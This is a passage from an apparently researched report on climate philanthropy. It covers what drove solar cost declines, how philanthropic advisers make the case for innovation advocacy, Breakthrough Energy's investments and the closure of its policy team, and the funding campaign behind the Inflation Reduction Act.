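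Dividing the credit for a fall in cost is difficult when several things improve at once. Suppose a module costs $10 a watt, then its efficiency doubles and the cost of making it halves. The cost per watt falls to $2.50. Whichever improvement is counted first appears to save $5, leaving $2.50 for the other. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which would credit each improvement with $3.75. For the rise in efficiency from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, they multiply a representative cost for the period, about $12.30 a watt, by the natural logarithm of 13/8, which is 0.49. This gives a saving of about $6 a watt from efficiency.

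| Source of the saving | 1980–2001 (%) | 2001–2012 (%) | 1980–2012 (%) | Main cause, according to Kavlak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24 | 12 | 23 | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22 | 14 | 21 | Half research, half scale |
| Lower silicon price | 18 | 3 | 16 | The chip industry, later scale |
| Less silicon used | 15 | 8 | 14 | Research |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11 | 16 | 11 | Research |
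| Larger factories | 8 | 36 | 11 | Scale |
| Fewer faulty products | 7 | 7 | 7 | Learning by doing |
| Other factory costs | −5 | 4 | −4 | Unclear |
| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 | $27.99 | |

Over the whole period, research by governments and companies accounts for 59% of the fall and economies of scale for 22%. Learning by doing, the small improvements that come from repeating a routine, accounts for another 7%.

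Kavlak and colleagues credit about 60% of the decline in solar costs to policies that stimulated demand. That figure combines the shares for scale and learning with half of the share for research, because they assumed that companies did half of the useful research and did it because subsidies and standards had created a market. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes roughly 30% of the decline to government-funded research.

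The 60% share due to demand policies depends heavily on how much of the research was private. It ranges from about 30% if company research achieved nothing to 88% if companies did all the useful research. Kavlak and colleagues could not separate the effects of public and private research. They assumed an even split because governments and companies have spent similar amounts on clean energy research. They also attribute every increase in factory size to policy, although some customers would have bought panels without a subsidy. They roughly estimate that at most 23% of the fall came from outside the solar industry, largely from computer chip makers, who had worked out how to grow silicon crystals and sold their rejected wafers to solar companies.

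The figures for the whole period also mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall happened. But a $4 module was still too expensive for most electricity buyers, and the last $3 of the fall did the most to make modules affordable. Economies of scale explain about 47% of the fall after 2001 and research 43%, while demand policies account for about 75% by the same method. Demand policies therefore look more important to a funder asking what made solar power competitive than to one asking what took the most dollars off the price.

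### Research first, then buyers

Gregory Nemet, who studies energy policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought statistical studies missed how knowledge moved between countries, so he interviewed 75 people in 18 countries. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet 2019) describes how different countries advanced the technology in turn. An American corporate laboratory made the first practical cell in 1954, and in the 1970s the US government funded a large research programme and bought panels itself. When American interest faded, Japanese electronics companies kept the technology going in niche products, and in 1994 Japan began the first big rooftop subsidy, with rebates that shrank over time. In 2000 Germany guaranteed a price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the world market, and German engineers built machines that automated production. Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of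 whom had trained in Australia, then built giant factories, and from 2013 China was also the largest market.

This history is a good reason not to treat the percentages as separate contributions. German households could subsidise panels in 2000 because earlier research had made panels worth installing. The American research of the 1970s would have done little for the climate if nobody had later bought enough panels to keep a large factory busy. Removing either the public research or the buyers would probably have prevented much more than 30% of the fall. Solar power needed technology push and then demand pull, with some overlap, and a government that stopped after the first stage would have had panels that were still too expensive for wide use.

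Plenty of evidence beyond solar power shows that buyers stimulate invention. Grubb, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, reviewed more than 200 papers and found that higher energy prices, carbon prices and policies that create markets nearly always lead companies to file more clean energy patents. They also concluded that large-scale deployment causes costs to fall, as well as responding to falling costs. But they left out studies that looked only at public research, and they didn't try to compare funding research with creating demand, so their review can't settle which one a donor should support.

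The type of demand policy matters. One analysis of 13 countries found that a 10% increase in the guaranteed price for solar power raised solar patents by 1–2%, with the larger effect where governments also funded research. A 10% tougher renewable portfolio standard raised them by only 0.3%. Other studies found that these standards encouraged wind patents but not solar ones, presumably because utilities could meet them with the cheapest renewable power. The standards that the Energy Foundation had promoted in American states therefore probably did less for a technology that was promising but still expensive.

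A Swedish working paper, *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (2026), is less favourable to demand pull. It links solar innovation to energy prices, research support and direct public investment, but finds no effect from support to consumers. This finding could still be consistent with Kavlak and colleagues' results, because a subsidy that increases production can cut costs without leading to new inventions.

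Dugoua and Moscona (2025) report in *The Economics of Climate Innovation* that there is not yet an accepted benchmark for dividing government funding between research and deployment. They favour steady funding for research and more selective support for deployment, since heavy subsidies can entrench whichever design leads at the time.

### The advisers' case for innovation advocacy

Founders Pledge made its first climate recommendations in 2018. In 2019 Let's Fund, a small group that researched causes and raised money for them, recommended the clean energy programme at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that had defended ARPA-E. Giving Green, which advises only on climate, started in 2020. All three supported charities that press governments to develop technologies other donors neglect. Founders Pledge and Giving Green both recommended the Clean Air Task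 Force, an American group whose work includes carbon capture and advanced nuclear power.

In the Founders Pledge report *A guide to navigating the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, Sandkuehler, Buxton-Walsh and colleagues (2021) estimate that the United States and the European Union will produce at most 15% of this century's emissions, yet most climate philanthropy went to those two places. They think this can be justified because rich countries do much of the world's energy research, and a technology that becomes cheap there can spread everywhere. They estimate that the indirect effects of American and European climate action can easily be ten times as large as the domestic ones.

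Cheap technology also reduces the need for diplomacy. A factory owner in Pakistan who can save money with solar panels will buy them whether or not the government has signed a climate agreement. Sandkuehler and colleagues prefer solutions that don't rely on close international cooperation or on people's willingness to pay for climate action, because both could decline. The ecomodernists had made much the same argument about cost, but the advisers turned it into recommendations donors could act on.

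In the climate models that Sandkuehler and colleagues cite, damage is about five times as great at 3°C of warming as at 1.5°C, and about 40 times as great at 6°C. Each degree between 3°C and 6°C therefore adds, on average, more than four times as much damage as each degree between 1.5°C and 3°C. The world is unlikely to warm by more than 3°C if solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars all succeed, so they advise donors to fund technologies that would matter if those fail, such as carbon capture and advanced nuclear power.

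This is sensible as insurance, and most other donors were not funding it. But it also makes the strategy hard to prove wrong, because if carbon capture stays expensive while solar power takes over, an adviser can say the insurance wasn't needed.

Innovation also looks more or less neglected depending on the budget. Dugoua and Moscona report that from 2021 to 2023 the US Department of Energy's ordinary budgets gave $12.4 billion to clean energy research and development, $2 billion to demonstration and $4 billion to deployment. The one-off spending laws of 2021 and 2022 gave the department another $1.7 billion for research, $33 billion for demonstration and $50.1 billion for deployment. Research got 2% of this new money, and demonstration, which funds first plants, got 39%.

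### What a tonne costs when the inputs change

One of Founders Pledge's grants shows how an adviser can arrive at a very low cost per tonne. Soon after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, Founders Pledge gave $400,000 to Carbon180, an American group that campaigns for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Carbon180 asked for more federal money and for a government programme to cut the cost of removal to $100 a tonne. The 2021 infrastructure law then provided $3.5 billion for direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air, and the Department of Energy adopted the $100 goal. Sandkuehler and colleagues think it plausible that Carbon180 had a significant influence, because few other groups were asking for this.

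A rough estimate needs three more inputs:

donor's cost per tonne = grant ÷ (credited share × chance of delivery × tonnes removed).

The credited share is how much the grant raised the chance that Congress would provide the money. The chance of delivery is the chance that the government spends the money and the machines work. At $100 a tonne, $3.5 billion would remove 35 million tonnes. The base case in the table assumes a 1% credited share and a 50% chance of delivery. These inputs are illustrative, and none comes from Founders Pledge.

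| Assumptions | Tonnes credited to the grant | Donor's cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 175,000 | $2.29 |
| 10% of the credit | 1,750,000 | $0.23 |
| 0.1% of the credit | 17,500 | $22.86 |
| 10% chance of delivery | 35,000 | $11.43 |
| Removal costs $500 a tonne | 35,000 | $11.43 |
| 0.1% credit, 10% chance and $500 a tonne | 700 | $571 |

The donor might therefore pay a tenth of the world's average carbon price of $21, or 27 times that price. The credited share affects this result more than any other input in the table. A 50% chance of delivery may also be too high, since the second Trump administration has withheld and cancelled money that Congress had approved.

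The main reason for making the grant is its supporters' hope that early direct air capture machines will make later ones cheap, as happened with solar panels. The base case leaves this out. The programme is hard to justify by the carbon it removes directly, because taxpayers would pay $100 a tonne, nearly five times the average carbon price. If the programme has a 1% chance of leading the world to remove another 10 billion tonnes, that adds 100 million expected tonnes to the original 35 million, and the donor's cost falls from $2.29 to $0.59 a tonne. With a 10% chance, the cost falls to $0.08 a tonne, and nearly all of the benefit depends on a guess about whether direct air capture will follow solar power's path.

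### Would it work a second time?

Martin Green, a solar researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that solar power's path was very predictable. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), a reply to Kavlak and colleagues, he argues that their method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. One of his examples, in pv magazine's *The butterfly effect of Chinese PV listings* (2019), is that Chinese manufacturers listed their shares in New York a few years before the 2008 financial crisis. American investors therefore helped pay for the factories, which no climate funder had planned.

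Green's objection is strongest against using solar power to forecast how another technology will develop. People study solar power because it succeeded. If governments had backed ten technologies with similar prospects and nine had stayed expensive, the average return would be far lower than solar power's record suggests. Carbon capture also had strong support, and *Design to Win* expected far more of it than it has delivered.

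Nemet agrees that many technologies don't fit the solar model. Solar cells are small and nearly identical, so manufacturers could make millions of them and improve the process as they went. Solar power also had niche customers before it could compete on the grid. He thinks small nuclear reactors and direct air capture share enough of these features to follow a similar path. But solar power took about six decades to become cheap. At that speed, a technology that starts now would be ready in the 2080s, so he spends much of his book on ways to go faster.

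Cheap equipment doesn't always spread by itself. According to Dugoua and Moscona, patent data suggest that clean technology has reached poorer countries only to a limited extent. Weak grids and expensive loans are part of the reason. Suppose a solar plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, runs for 25 years and produces 1,700 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. If the owner can borrow at 5%, they have to sell the electricity for about 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to repay the loan. At 12%, they have to charge 7.5 cents for electricity from the same plant. A donor who wants more solar panels in countries where loans are expensive might do better to work on lending than on research.

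The advisers can accept this objection without abandoning their argument, and Founders Pledge has partly done so. But accepting it weakens the claim that innovation in rich countries is enough, because somebody still has to work on grids, loans and local politics in the places where most emissions will occur.

### How the recommendations changed

The advisers later changed their initial recommendations. In 2018 Founders Pledge recommended the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, which works on forest protection in the UN talks, alongside the Clean Air Task Force. Giving Green initially recommended the education arm of the Sunrise Movement, a youth protest group, but later dropped it.

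By late 2021 Founders Pledge thought American innovation advocacy was becoming well funded. It had given $850,000 to the Clean Air Task Force just after Biden's election, but Sandkuehler and colleagues concluded that further grants for quick wins in Washington would add little. Founders Pledge instead paid for the task force to expand into China, India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where it could try to prevent lock-in. Innovation advocacy and preventing lock-in each partly insure against the other's failure, because better technology is least useful where new coal plants will run for decades regardless. Founders Pledge also backed Future Cleantech Architects, a German group, because Europe had few such groups.

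Events in 2025 reversed part of this judgement. In January Founders Pledge advised donors on the assumption that federal agencies would stay intact and Congress would keep control of spending. Both assumptions soon looked doubtful, and the fund held back some larger grants. In March Breakthrough Energy closed its policy programme, which had been the biggest funder of energy innovation advocacy. The closure left the field, which had seemed crowded in 2021, short of money again. Within a month the fund had put $3.5 million into a new organisation, the Innovation Initiative, so that former Breakthrough staff could continue their work, according to Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025).

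Another defensive grant, of $1 million, went to DEPLOY/US, which coordinated eight conservative and centre-right groups to protect the Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office. The office lends to energy projects that banks consider too risky. Congress kept it, and Founders Pledge describes the campaign as a success. The groups may well have helped, but the office also had a powerful supporter in Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, who praised it. Congress also gave the office a programme called Energy Dominance Financing, so it may not lend mainly to clean energy.

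After Congress passed its main budget law in July 2025, the fund moved away from emergency defence. Its largest commitment that year was $22.8 million to DEPLOY/US, 59% of the $38.8 million it granted. Founders Pledge argues that climate progress that relies entirely on Democrats will collapse whenever they lose power. It estimates that in late 2024, all the right-of-centre groups working on climate and clean energy in the United States were together receiving only about $30 million a year.

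The DEPLOY/US grant sets aside $7 million for innovation policy, $4 million for permitting reform to speed up approval of energy projects, and $10 million for building up the groups and covering running costs. These priorities are far from the simple case for research budgets and closer to what critics of the cap-and-trade campaign had asked for. The grant responds to the criticism that the advisers neglected politics, but its effects will be even harder to measure, because donors can look up a research budget but nobody records how many Republican votes a stronger network of conservative groups produced.

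The fund spent much less on European innovation policy. It gave $1.2 million to the EU Climate Innovation Hub, which coordinates advocacy groups, and $456,000 to a Cambridge institute that brings companies into the debate. Roughly €700 billion for climate and the environment is at stake in the EU's negotiations over its 2028–2034 budget. The fund's support for the Hub began too late to influence the two European Commission plans that Founders Pledge cites as early results, the Clean Industrial Deal and the Affordable Energy Action Plan. Founders Pledge reports that both closely match the Hub's priorities, but the Commission published them in February 2025, and by the fund's own account its support started in April. The Hub's members may have influenced the plans without the grant.

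In December 2025 the fund also gave $5 million to Quantified Carbon, which promotes replacing the boilers of Asian coal plants with clean heat sources while keeping the rest of the equipment. The fund plans more work in China, Japan and South Korea in 2026. It also expects to back ideas it can't yet name, because in each of the previous three years it made new kinds of grants that it hadn't predicted.

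## Breakthrough Energy: venture investment paired with policy work, 2015–2026

Bill Gates had campaigned for public energy research since 2010 with other executives in the American Energy Innovation Council. In 2015 he started Breakthrough Energy, which would also invest in companies that turned such research into products. Venture capital firms had tried this a few years earlier and lost more than half their money.

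### The first clean technology boom

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies with other people's money. It usually lasts ten years. The managers spend about five years investing in ten to twenty companies and five selling the shares. They expect most of the companies to fail, so they look for businesses that could quickly return 10 to 100 times the investment.

In the mid-2000s, clean technology seemed a good fit for venture capital because fossil fuel prices were rising and several governments were subsidising renewable energy. Venture firms invested $1.75 billion in the sector in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008. Many of the companies then collapsed, and annual investment fell to about $2 billion by 2013.

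*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) tracked companies that raised their first main round of venture capital between 2006 and 2011. More than 90% of the clean technology companies funded after 2007 failed to return the original investment. Results varied greatly depending on what a company sold.

| Type of company | Returned to early investors per dollar | Example |
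|---|---|---|
| Software and software-based devices | About $3.50 | Nest (thermostats) |
| Finance for projects using proven technology | $0.25 | Solar farm developers |
| Other services | $0.20 | Efficiency consultants |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 | Solyndra (solar tubes) |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 | Better Place (car charging) |

Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why new materials and chemistry were a poor fit for these funds. Developing the new science took longer than the three to five years investors would wait. Companies often had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while they were still developing the technology. Their products then had to compete on price with ordinary silicon panels, oil or gas, which left little profit to pay for more research. And the utilities and industrial firms that might have bought these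 companies didn't want risky start-ups.

Gaddy and colleagues think medical start-ups did better than clean technology companies because they had more potential buyers, since drug companies often buy a start-up before regulators have approved its product. Their figures give this only modest support. About 6% of medical start-ups found a buyer, while a little under 4% of clean technology companies found one on good terms.

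The estimates are rough, because investors rarely publish their returns. Gaddy and colleagues assumed that early investors owned 12% of each company when it was sold or listed, and they counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without raising money. Assuming 16% ownership instead would raise the return for new materials from 17 cents to 22 cents, which is still terrible. The choice of years affects the results more. Tesla raised its first round in 2004, just too early to be included in the study, and those investors made about 26 times their money.

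Bad luck also contributed to investors' losses. Fracking made natural gas cheap, the financial crisis made loans scarce, and Chinese factories produced a glut of solar panels. Those panels helped ruin Solyndra, but they also reduced emissions far more than Solyndra was likely to.

### An investor that also lobbied

Gates announced his plan at the Paris climate conference in 2015 with a group of wealthy investors called the Breakthrough Energy Coalition. At the same event, twenty countries signed Mission Innovation, a pledge to double their public spending on clean energy research to $30 billion a year by 2020. Governments were meant to pay for more research, and the investors were meant to fund companies that grew out of it.

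The governments as a group missed their target. The United States would have had to double a budget of roughly $6 billion to do its share, but Congress raised it by much less.

The investors' main vehicle was Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which began raising money in 2016. Its backers, including Jeff Bezos and Michael Bloomberg, agreed to a 20-year fund, twice the usual length, which reduced the pressure for quick returns. The fund would invest in a company only if its technology could eventually cut emissions by at least half a billion tonnes a year, about 1% of the world's total.

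That threshold is useful for excluding products that could never matter much, such as a gadget for a small luxury market, but it is a poor guide to what the portfolio will achieve. If 150 companies each cut half a billion tonnes a year, the total would be 75 billion tonnes, which is more than the world emits annually. Most of them must therefore fall short or compete to cut the same emissions.

Patient investment wasn't enough to build factories, so in 2021 Breakthrough Energy added Catalyst, the programme that helped to pay for LanzaJet's jet fuel plant. Mario Fernandez, who later led Catalyst, said in an interview quoted by Latitude Media that infrastructure investors want a technology with a long record, many hours of operation and a long-term customer contract, and projects big enough to absorb hundreds of millions of dollars. A company building its first plant has almost none of this.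 Catalyst offered such companies a mix of grants and investment, funded by philanthropy and by corporations such as Microsoft, General Motors and American Airlines.

Breakthrough Energy paired its investments with policy work. It employed advocates in Washington and Europe and gave grants to outside groups, including Third Way. It supported nuclear power and direct air capture, which many environmental groups opposed or ignored. Gates also lobbied senators for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

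| Part of Breakthrough Energy | What it pays or paid for | Known size | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | Founders at the earliest stage | Not published | Spared in the 2025 cuts |
| Ventures | Shares in start-ups | About $4 billion under management | Still operating |
| Catalyst | First commercial plants | $1–1.5 billion raised | No new investments |
| Policy and advocacy | Staff and grants to other groups | Not published | Closed in 2025 |

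### The green premium

Gates chose technologies, and explained the need for policy, with a measure he calls the green premium. Breakthrough Energy's *The Green Premium* defines it as the extra cost of choosing a clean product over one that emits more greenhouse gases:

green premium = price of the clean product − price of the usual one.

In a 2021 TIME article, Gates used jet fuel to illustrate the premium. Ordinary jet fuel had recently cost an average of $2.22 a gallon in the United States, and advanced biofuel cost $5.35, so the premium was $3.13, or about 140%. Breakthrough Energy recommends using clean products as widely as possible now where the premium is small, and prioritizing research to lower it where it is large.

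The jet fuel figures also show why Gates wanted more than one kind of policy. Burning a gallon of jet fuel releases a little under 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Even if the biofuel released none, a carbon price would have to reach about $320 a tonne to make the two fuels cost the same. That is 15 times the world's average carbon price, and no government is likely to charge airlines that much. But if better technology halved the biofuel's premium, a carbon price of $160 a tonne would be enough, and a rule requiring airlines to use some clean fuel would cost passengers half as much.

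In Fortune (2021), Gates called for much more public research, rules requiring a certain share of electricity or fuel to be clean, and a price on carbon. He thought governments should make clean products cheaper and fossil fuels more expensive. His approach was broader than the Breakthrough Institute's earlier argument for putting cheap clean energy first.

The measure has some of the same weaknesses as the cost curves that ClimateWorks used. A rise in the oil price shrinks the premium on clean jet fuel even if the technology hasn't improved. A premium of zero also doesn't guarantee sales. Gates (2025) writes in *Three tough truths about climate* that several companies can make clean cement at no extra cost but need years to win customers and build factories.

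### What the investments have produced

Breakthrough Energy Ventures raised about $2 billion for its first two funds. In 2024 it was seeking another $839 million for a third, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates’ Breakthrough Energy cuts climate policy team and partnership support* (2025). Latitude Media puts the total for all three at more than $3.5 billion. The money has gone to roughly 150 start-ups, and Gates said in October 2025 that 30 or 40 of them had failed, according to NDTV.

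The failure rate of 20–27% can't be compared with the 90% in the first boom. Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as a failure if it didn't repay its early investors, even if it was still open. Gates was apparently counting companies that had gone under, and many of the rest are still young. Weak start-ups tend to close early, and a successful hardware company may need more than a decade to repay its investors.

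Catalyst's results are easier to see because it paid for physical plants. Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026) reports that it supported ten companies and spent "high hundreds of millions of dollars". LanzaJet now makes jet fuel in Georgia. In October 2025, Rondo switched on a large commercial "thermal battery", which stores electricity as heat, at an oil producer's site in California. Catalyst also put $100 million into the first commercial plant of Fervo, the geothermal company that had earlier received ARPA-E support. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) calls that investment well timed.

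Catalyst hoped its money would help mobilise $15 billion for new plants. Reports put its own fund at between just over $1 billion and $1.5 billion, so each dollar had to support at least ten dollars of construction. In LanzaJet's case, each dollar supported only four. At that rate, even $1.5 billion would have supported $6 billion.

None of this shows how much the investments cut emissions. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a 100-megawatt geothermal plant that runs 90% of the time and replaces gas power. The plant would avoid about 315,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 9.5 million tonnes over 30 years.

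| What would have happened without the investment | Tonnes it avoided | Investment per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have built the plant | 9.5 million | $11 |
| Others would have built it a year later | 315,000 | $317 |
| Others would have built it at the same time | 0 | No climate benefit |

The investor could earn the same profit in all three cases. If it gets the $100 million back with interest, the tonnes in the first two cases effectively cost it nothing, which makes investing more attractive than giving grants. But a good profit also suggests that someone else might have made the investment. The table leaves out what the builders of later plants learn from this one, which Gates would regard as the main benefit.

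Breakthrough Energy Ventures probably made the most difference at the beginning. Its first fund, about $1 billion, equaled half a year of venture investment in clean technology when the sector was still recovering from its losses. By 2025 energy start-ups were raising $27 billion a year, though that figure covers a wider range of companies, and the fund's $4 billion equaled less than two months of that total.

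In his 2025 essay, Gates notes that the International Energy Agency once expected the world to emit 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2040 and now expects 30 billion. He attributes this to cheaper solar power, wind power, batteries and electric cars. The lower forecast supports his general case for innovation, but it isn't evidence that his fund worked, because the price of solar panels had already fallen by more than half before Breakthrough Energy existed.

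### Closing the policy side

Breakthrough Energy cut its grant budget in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. In March it dismissed its US policy team, all its European staff and most of the people who worked with other climate groups, but left its investment arms untouched. More than three dozen employees lost their jobs, according to Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended*.

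Gelles (2025) reported the reasoning in the New York Times, citing people familiar with Gates's thinking. Gates had concluded that the team was unlikely to have much effect in Washington with Republicans controlling the White House and both houses of Congress. The team was also one of the largest and most expensive parts of the organisation.

This makes sense if the team's job was to win new climate laws, but less sense if it was to defend existing ones. Congress was about to decide whether to repeal the clean energy tax credits that Gates had lobbied for, and in the leverage formula a dollar of subsidy saved is worth as much as a dollar gained. The chance of saving the credits may have been low, but they were worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

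In a 2023 interview with Heatmap, Gates had warned that repealing the law would do lasting damage even if Democrats later restored it, because companies would remember the repeal. He said an investor considering a 30-year project would think, "half the time, I'm stupid". Many of Breakthrough Energy's own companies were planning such projects.

Closing the office also hurt groups that relied on its grants, such as Third Way's energy team. A donor who provides much of a small field's funding can do a lot of harm by leaving suddenly. In May, Gates announced that he would give 99% of his remaining wealth to the Gates Foundation, which works mainly on health and poverty.

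### A new set of priorities

In an essay published on 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, Gates argued that climate change was a serious problem but would not end civilisation. He said a "doomsday" view was drawing money away from better ways to help poor people. He wanted donors and governments to compare climate projects with vaccines, which he said could save a life for a little more than $1,000. Worland (2025), in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo*, reports that Gates told journalists at a meeting he would accept another 0.1°C of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

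Gates's essay, which Trump praised, was less of a retreat from climate work than many readers thought. Gates still wanted to bring the green premium to zero in every sector, and he said he was putting more of his own money into clean technology companies, with any profits going to the Gates Foundation.

Worland's main criticism is that Gates concentrates on technical solutions and takes a narrow view of politics. The essay gives this some support, because it urges policymakers to protect "funding for clean technologies and the policies that promote them" seven months after Gates had dismissed the people he paid to make that case in Washington and Europe. Gates still thought policy was necessary after he stopped funding most of the advocacy for it. In January 2026 he went further than the essay and wrote that government policies in rich countries were "still critical" because costs won't fall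 until new technologies reach scale, according to Bloomberg's *Gates Warns ‘Market Forces’ Not Enough to Address Climate Change* (2026).

Catalyst was next, with Breakthrough Energy confirming in February 2026 that the programme had stopped making new investments and had laid off staff, including Fernandez. It had no immediate plan to raise more money. People familiar with Catalyst told Axios that its mixture of grants and investment had been hard to run, and that the programme had changed direction several times. This isn't surprising, since a donor to a grant programme and an investor who expects a return want different things from the same plant.

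The federal government was pulling out of the same kind of project, and the Department of Energy had cancelled billions of dollars in awards, including some to Catalyst's companies. Lara Pierpoint, who helps philanthropists fund early climate technology at Prime Coalition, told Latitude Media, "There isn't a replacement for what Catalyst was doing." A group of venture firms, including Breakthrough Energy Ventures, has started a coalition for companies at this stage, but its first target was $300 million, far less than Catalyst raised.

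Breakthrough Energy is now mostly an investor, and the market has changed again. In *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding*, McDonnell (2026) reported in September that data centres' demand for electricity was bringing new investors into the field. Specialist climate funds were still heading for their worst year of fundraising since 2015. Rozmaryn (2026), in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*, considers this good news because ordinary investors are now buying what only climate funds used to buy. He may be right about geothermal and nuclear power, which data centres can use. It's harder to see who will replace specialist funds in cement, where customers can buy a cheap and familiar product.

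### A cement plant without its grant

Sublime Systems, a Massachusetts company, shows what can happen to an investment in technology when policy changes. Like the five cement companies Gates lists in his essay, Sublime was trying to get from a working process to a first commercial plant. Manufacturers usually make cement by heating limestone in a kiln, which releases carbon dioxide from both the fuel and the stone. Sublime uses electricity and chemicals to make cement from other rocks.

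In March 2024 the Biden administration awarded Sublime $87 million, half the cost of a plant in Holyoke. The Trump administration cancelled the award in 2025. Sublime stopped construction that December and cut two-thirds of its 80 to 90 staff in March 2026. The company blamed the loss of the grant for its trouble raising the rest of the money.

A cancelled grant can cost a company more than the grant itself, because private investors may withdraw too. The award implies that the plant would cost about $174 million. Suppose private investors valued the finished plant at $120 million. With the grant, they would pay $87 million and gain $33 million. Without it, they would pay the full cost and lose $54 million, so they would not invest.

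Gallucci reports in *Clean cement startup Sublime cuts jobs after Trump pulled funding* that Microsoft had agreed to buy up to 622,500 tonnes of Sublime's cement products. But the Holyoke plant was designed to produce only about 30,000 tons a year, according to Construction Dive. At that rate, filling the whole order would have taken about 20 years. The contract depended on bigger plants, which Sublime could hardly finance before it had built the Holyoke plant.

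The grant would have been an expensive way to cut emissions directly. If each tonne of Sublime's cement avoids 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the plant would avoid 24,000 tonnes a year. Over 30 years, taxpayers would pay about $120 a tonne, nearly six times the average carbon price. The case for the grant was that a working plant might make the next one cheaper and easier to finance. Cancelling the grant halfway lost most of that benefit.

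Sublime still hopes to open plants in the United States and Europe by 2030. It has appealed to the Department of Energy, but Latitude Media found little progress after nearly ten months, perhaps because the department had lost so many staff. Other companies with cancelled grants may survive, since some have richer owners or cheaper projects.

### Frontier's promise to buy

Frontier uses private money to create demand for carbon removal, whereas Catalyst used it to build plants. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in April 2022 and promised to spend $925 million on permanent carbon removal by 2030. They borrowed the idea from donors who had promised in advance to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, to give manufacturers a reason to build production capacity.

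Frontier pays some very young companies in advance to remove small amounts of carbon dioxide. Its larger contracts set a price and a quantity, and the buyers pay most of the money only after the company has removed the carbon dioxide. If the machines don't work, the buyers keep that money. Catalyst could lose everything it had put into a plant that failed.

Frontier pays by the tonne, so its direct effect on the climate is easier to measure than a venture fund's. That effect is small. At $500 a tonne, $925 million would remove 1.85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as the world emits in half an hour. Frontier therefore looks for methods that could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne and remove more than half a billion tonnes a year, a threshold similar to that of Breakthrough Energy Ventures.

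A company with a Frontier contract still has to find money for its plant. The contract can help persuade a lender, but even a large contract like Sublime's doesn't guarantee financing. Purchase contracts and plant funding work better together. Heirloom, which uses limestone to remove carbon dioxide from the air, received money from Catalyst and orders from Frontier.

Carbon removal depends on policy even more than clean cement does. Builders need cement anyway, so a clean version only has to match the usual price. Hardly anyone needs carbon dioxide removed from the air for their own use, so the green premium is the entire cost. Even if Frontier brings the price down to $100 a tonne, only governments could pay to remove billions of tonnes or require polluters to pay.

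## The campaign for the Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal, 2018–2026

In August 2022, twelve years after the Senate gave up on cap and trade, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Donors had spent years funding policy advocacy for such a law. The act mostly subsidised technology, and Congress repealed much of it less than three years later.

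### Why Congress chose subsidies

The law provided $369 billion for energy, climate and environmental justice over ten years, according to NRDC's *With the Inflation Reduction Act, Congress Takes a Monumental Step*. It funded grants and loans, but most of the law's effect on emissions was to come from tax credits. Companies could claim them for building wind and solar farms, nuclear plants, battery factories and carbon capture equipment, and households could claim them for buying electric cars and heat pumps. The credits had no spending limit, so their total cost depended on how many companies and households claimed them. Congress's tax staff first estimated their five-year cost at about $80 billion and later roughly quadrupled the estimate, according to Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026).

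Democrats held 50 of the 100 Senate seats and had Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote, so they used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. A clean energy standard would not have qualified, but a carbon tax would have, because it raises revenue. The main obstacle to a carbon tax was political. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia whose vote the party needed, had shot a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement. Activists also failed to win a program that would have paid utilities that added clean power and fined those that fell short, which would have worked much like a clean energy standard.

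Manchin was more willing to pay for new technology. According to Accounting Today's *Bill Gates and the secret push to save Biden's climate bill*, the law let companies take credits for hydrogen, carbon capture and advanced manufacturing as cash, which helps start-ups that owe little tax. Manchin refused to extend cash payments widely to solar and wind developers because he wanted the payments to favour innovative projects.

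Some funders that had backed cap and trade were moving in the same direction. In late 2019 and early 2020, the Hewlett Foundation began making more grants for technology and innovation policy. Its *U.S. Climate Strategy* (2024) makes public investment central to its American work. Peter Teague, who had written the foreword to *The Death of Environmentalism* twenty years earlier, helped draft the strategy.

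### What donors paid for

Foundations paid for research, coalition-building and public education, while groups free to lobby bought advertisements naming particular senators. The table lists the best-documented contributions. Its main sources are Inside Philanthropy's *What Was Philanthropy’s Role in Passing the Biggest Climate Bill* and the advertisers' own announcements.

| Work | Who did it | Known funders | Documented money |
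|---|---|---|---|
| Policy design | A National Academies committee | Sloan, Heising-Simons, ClearPath, Gates Ventures and others | Not published |
| Labour and environmental alliance | BlueGreen Alliance | Energy Foundation, Hewlett, MacArthur, Heising-Simons, Schmidt Family | Not published |
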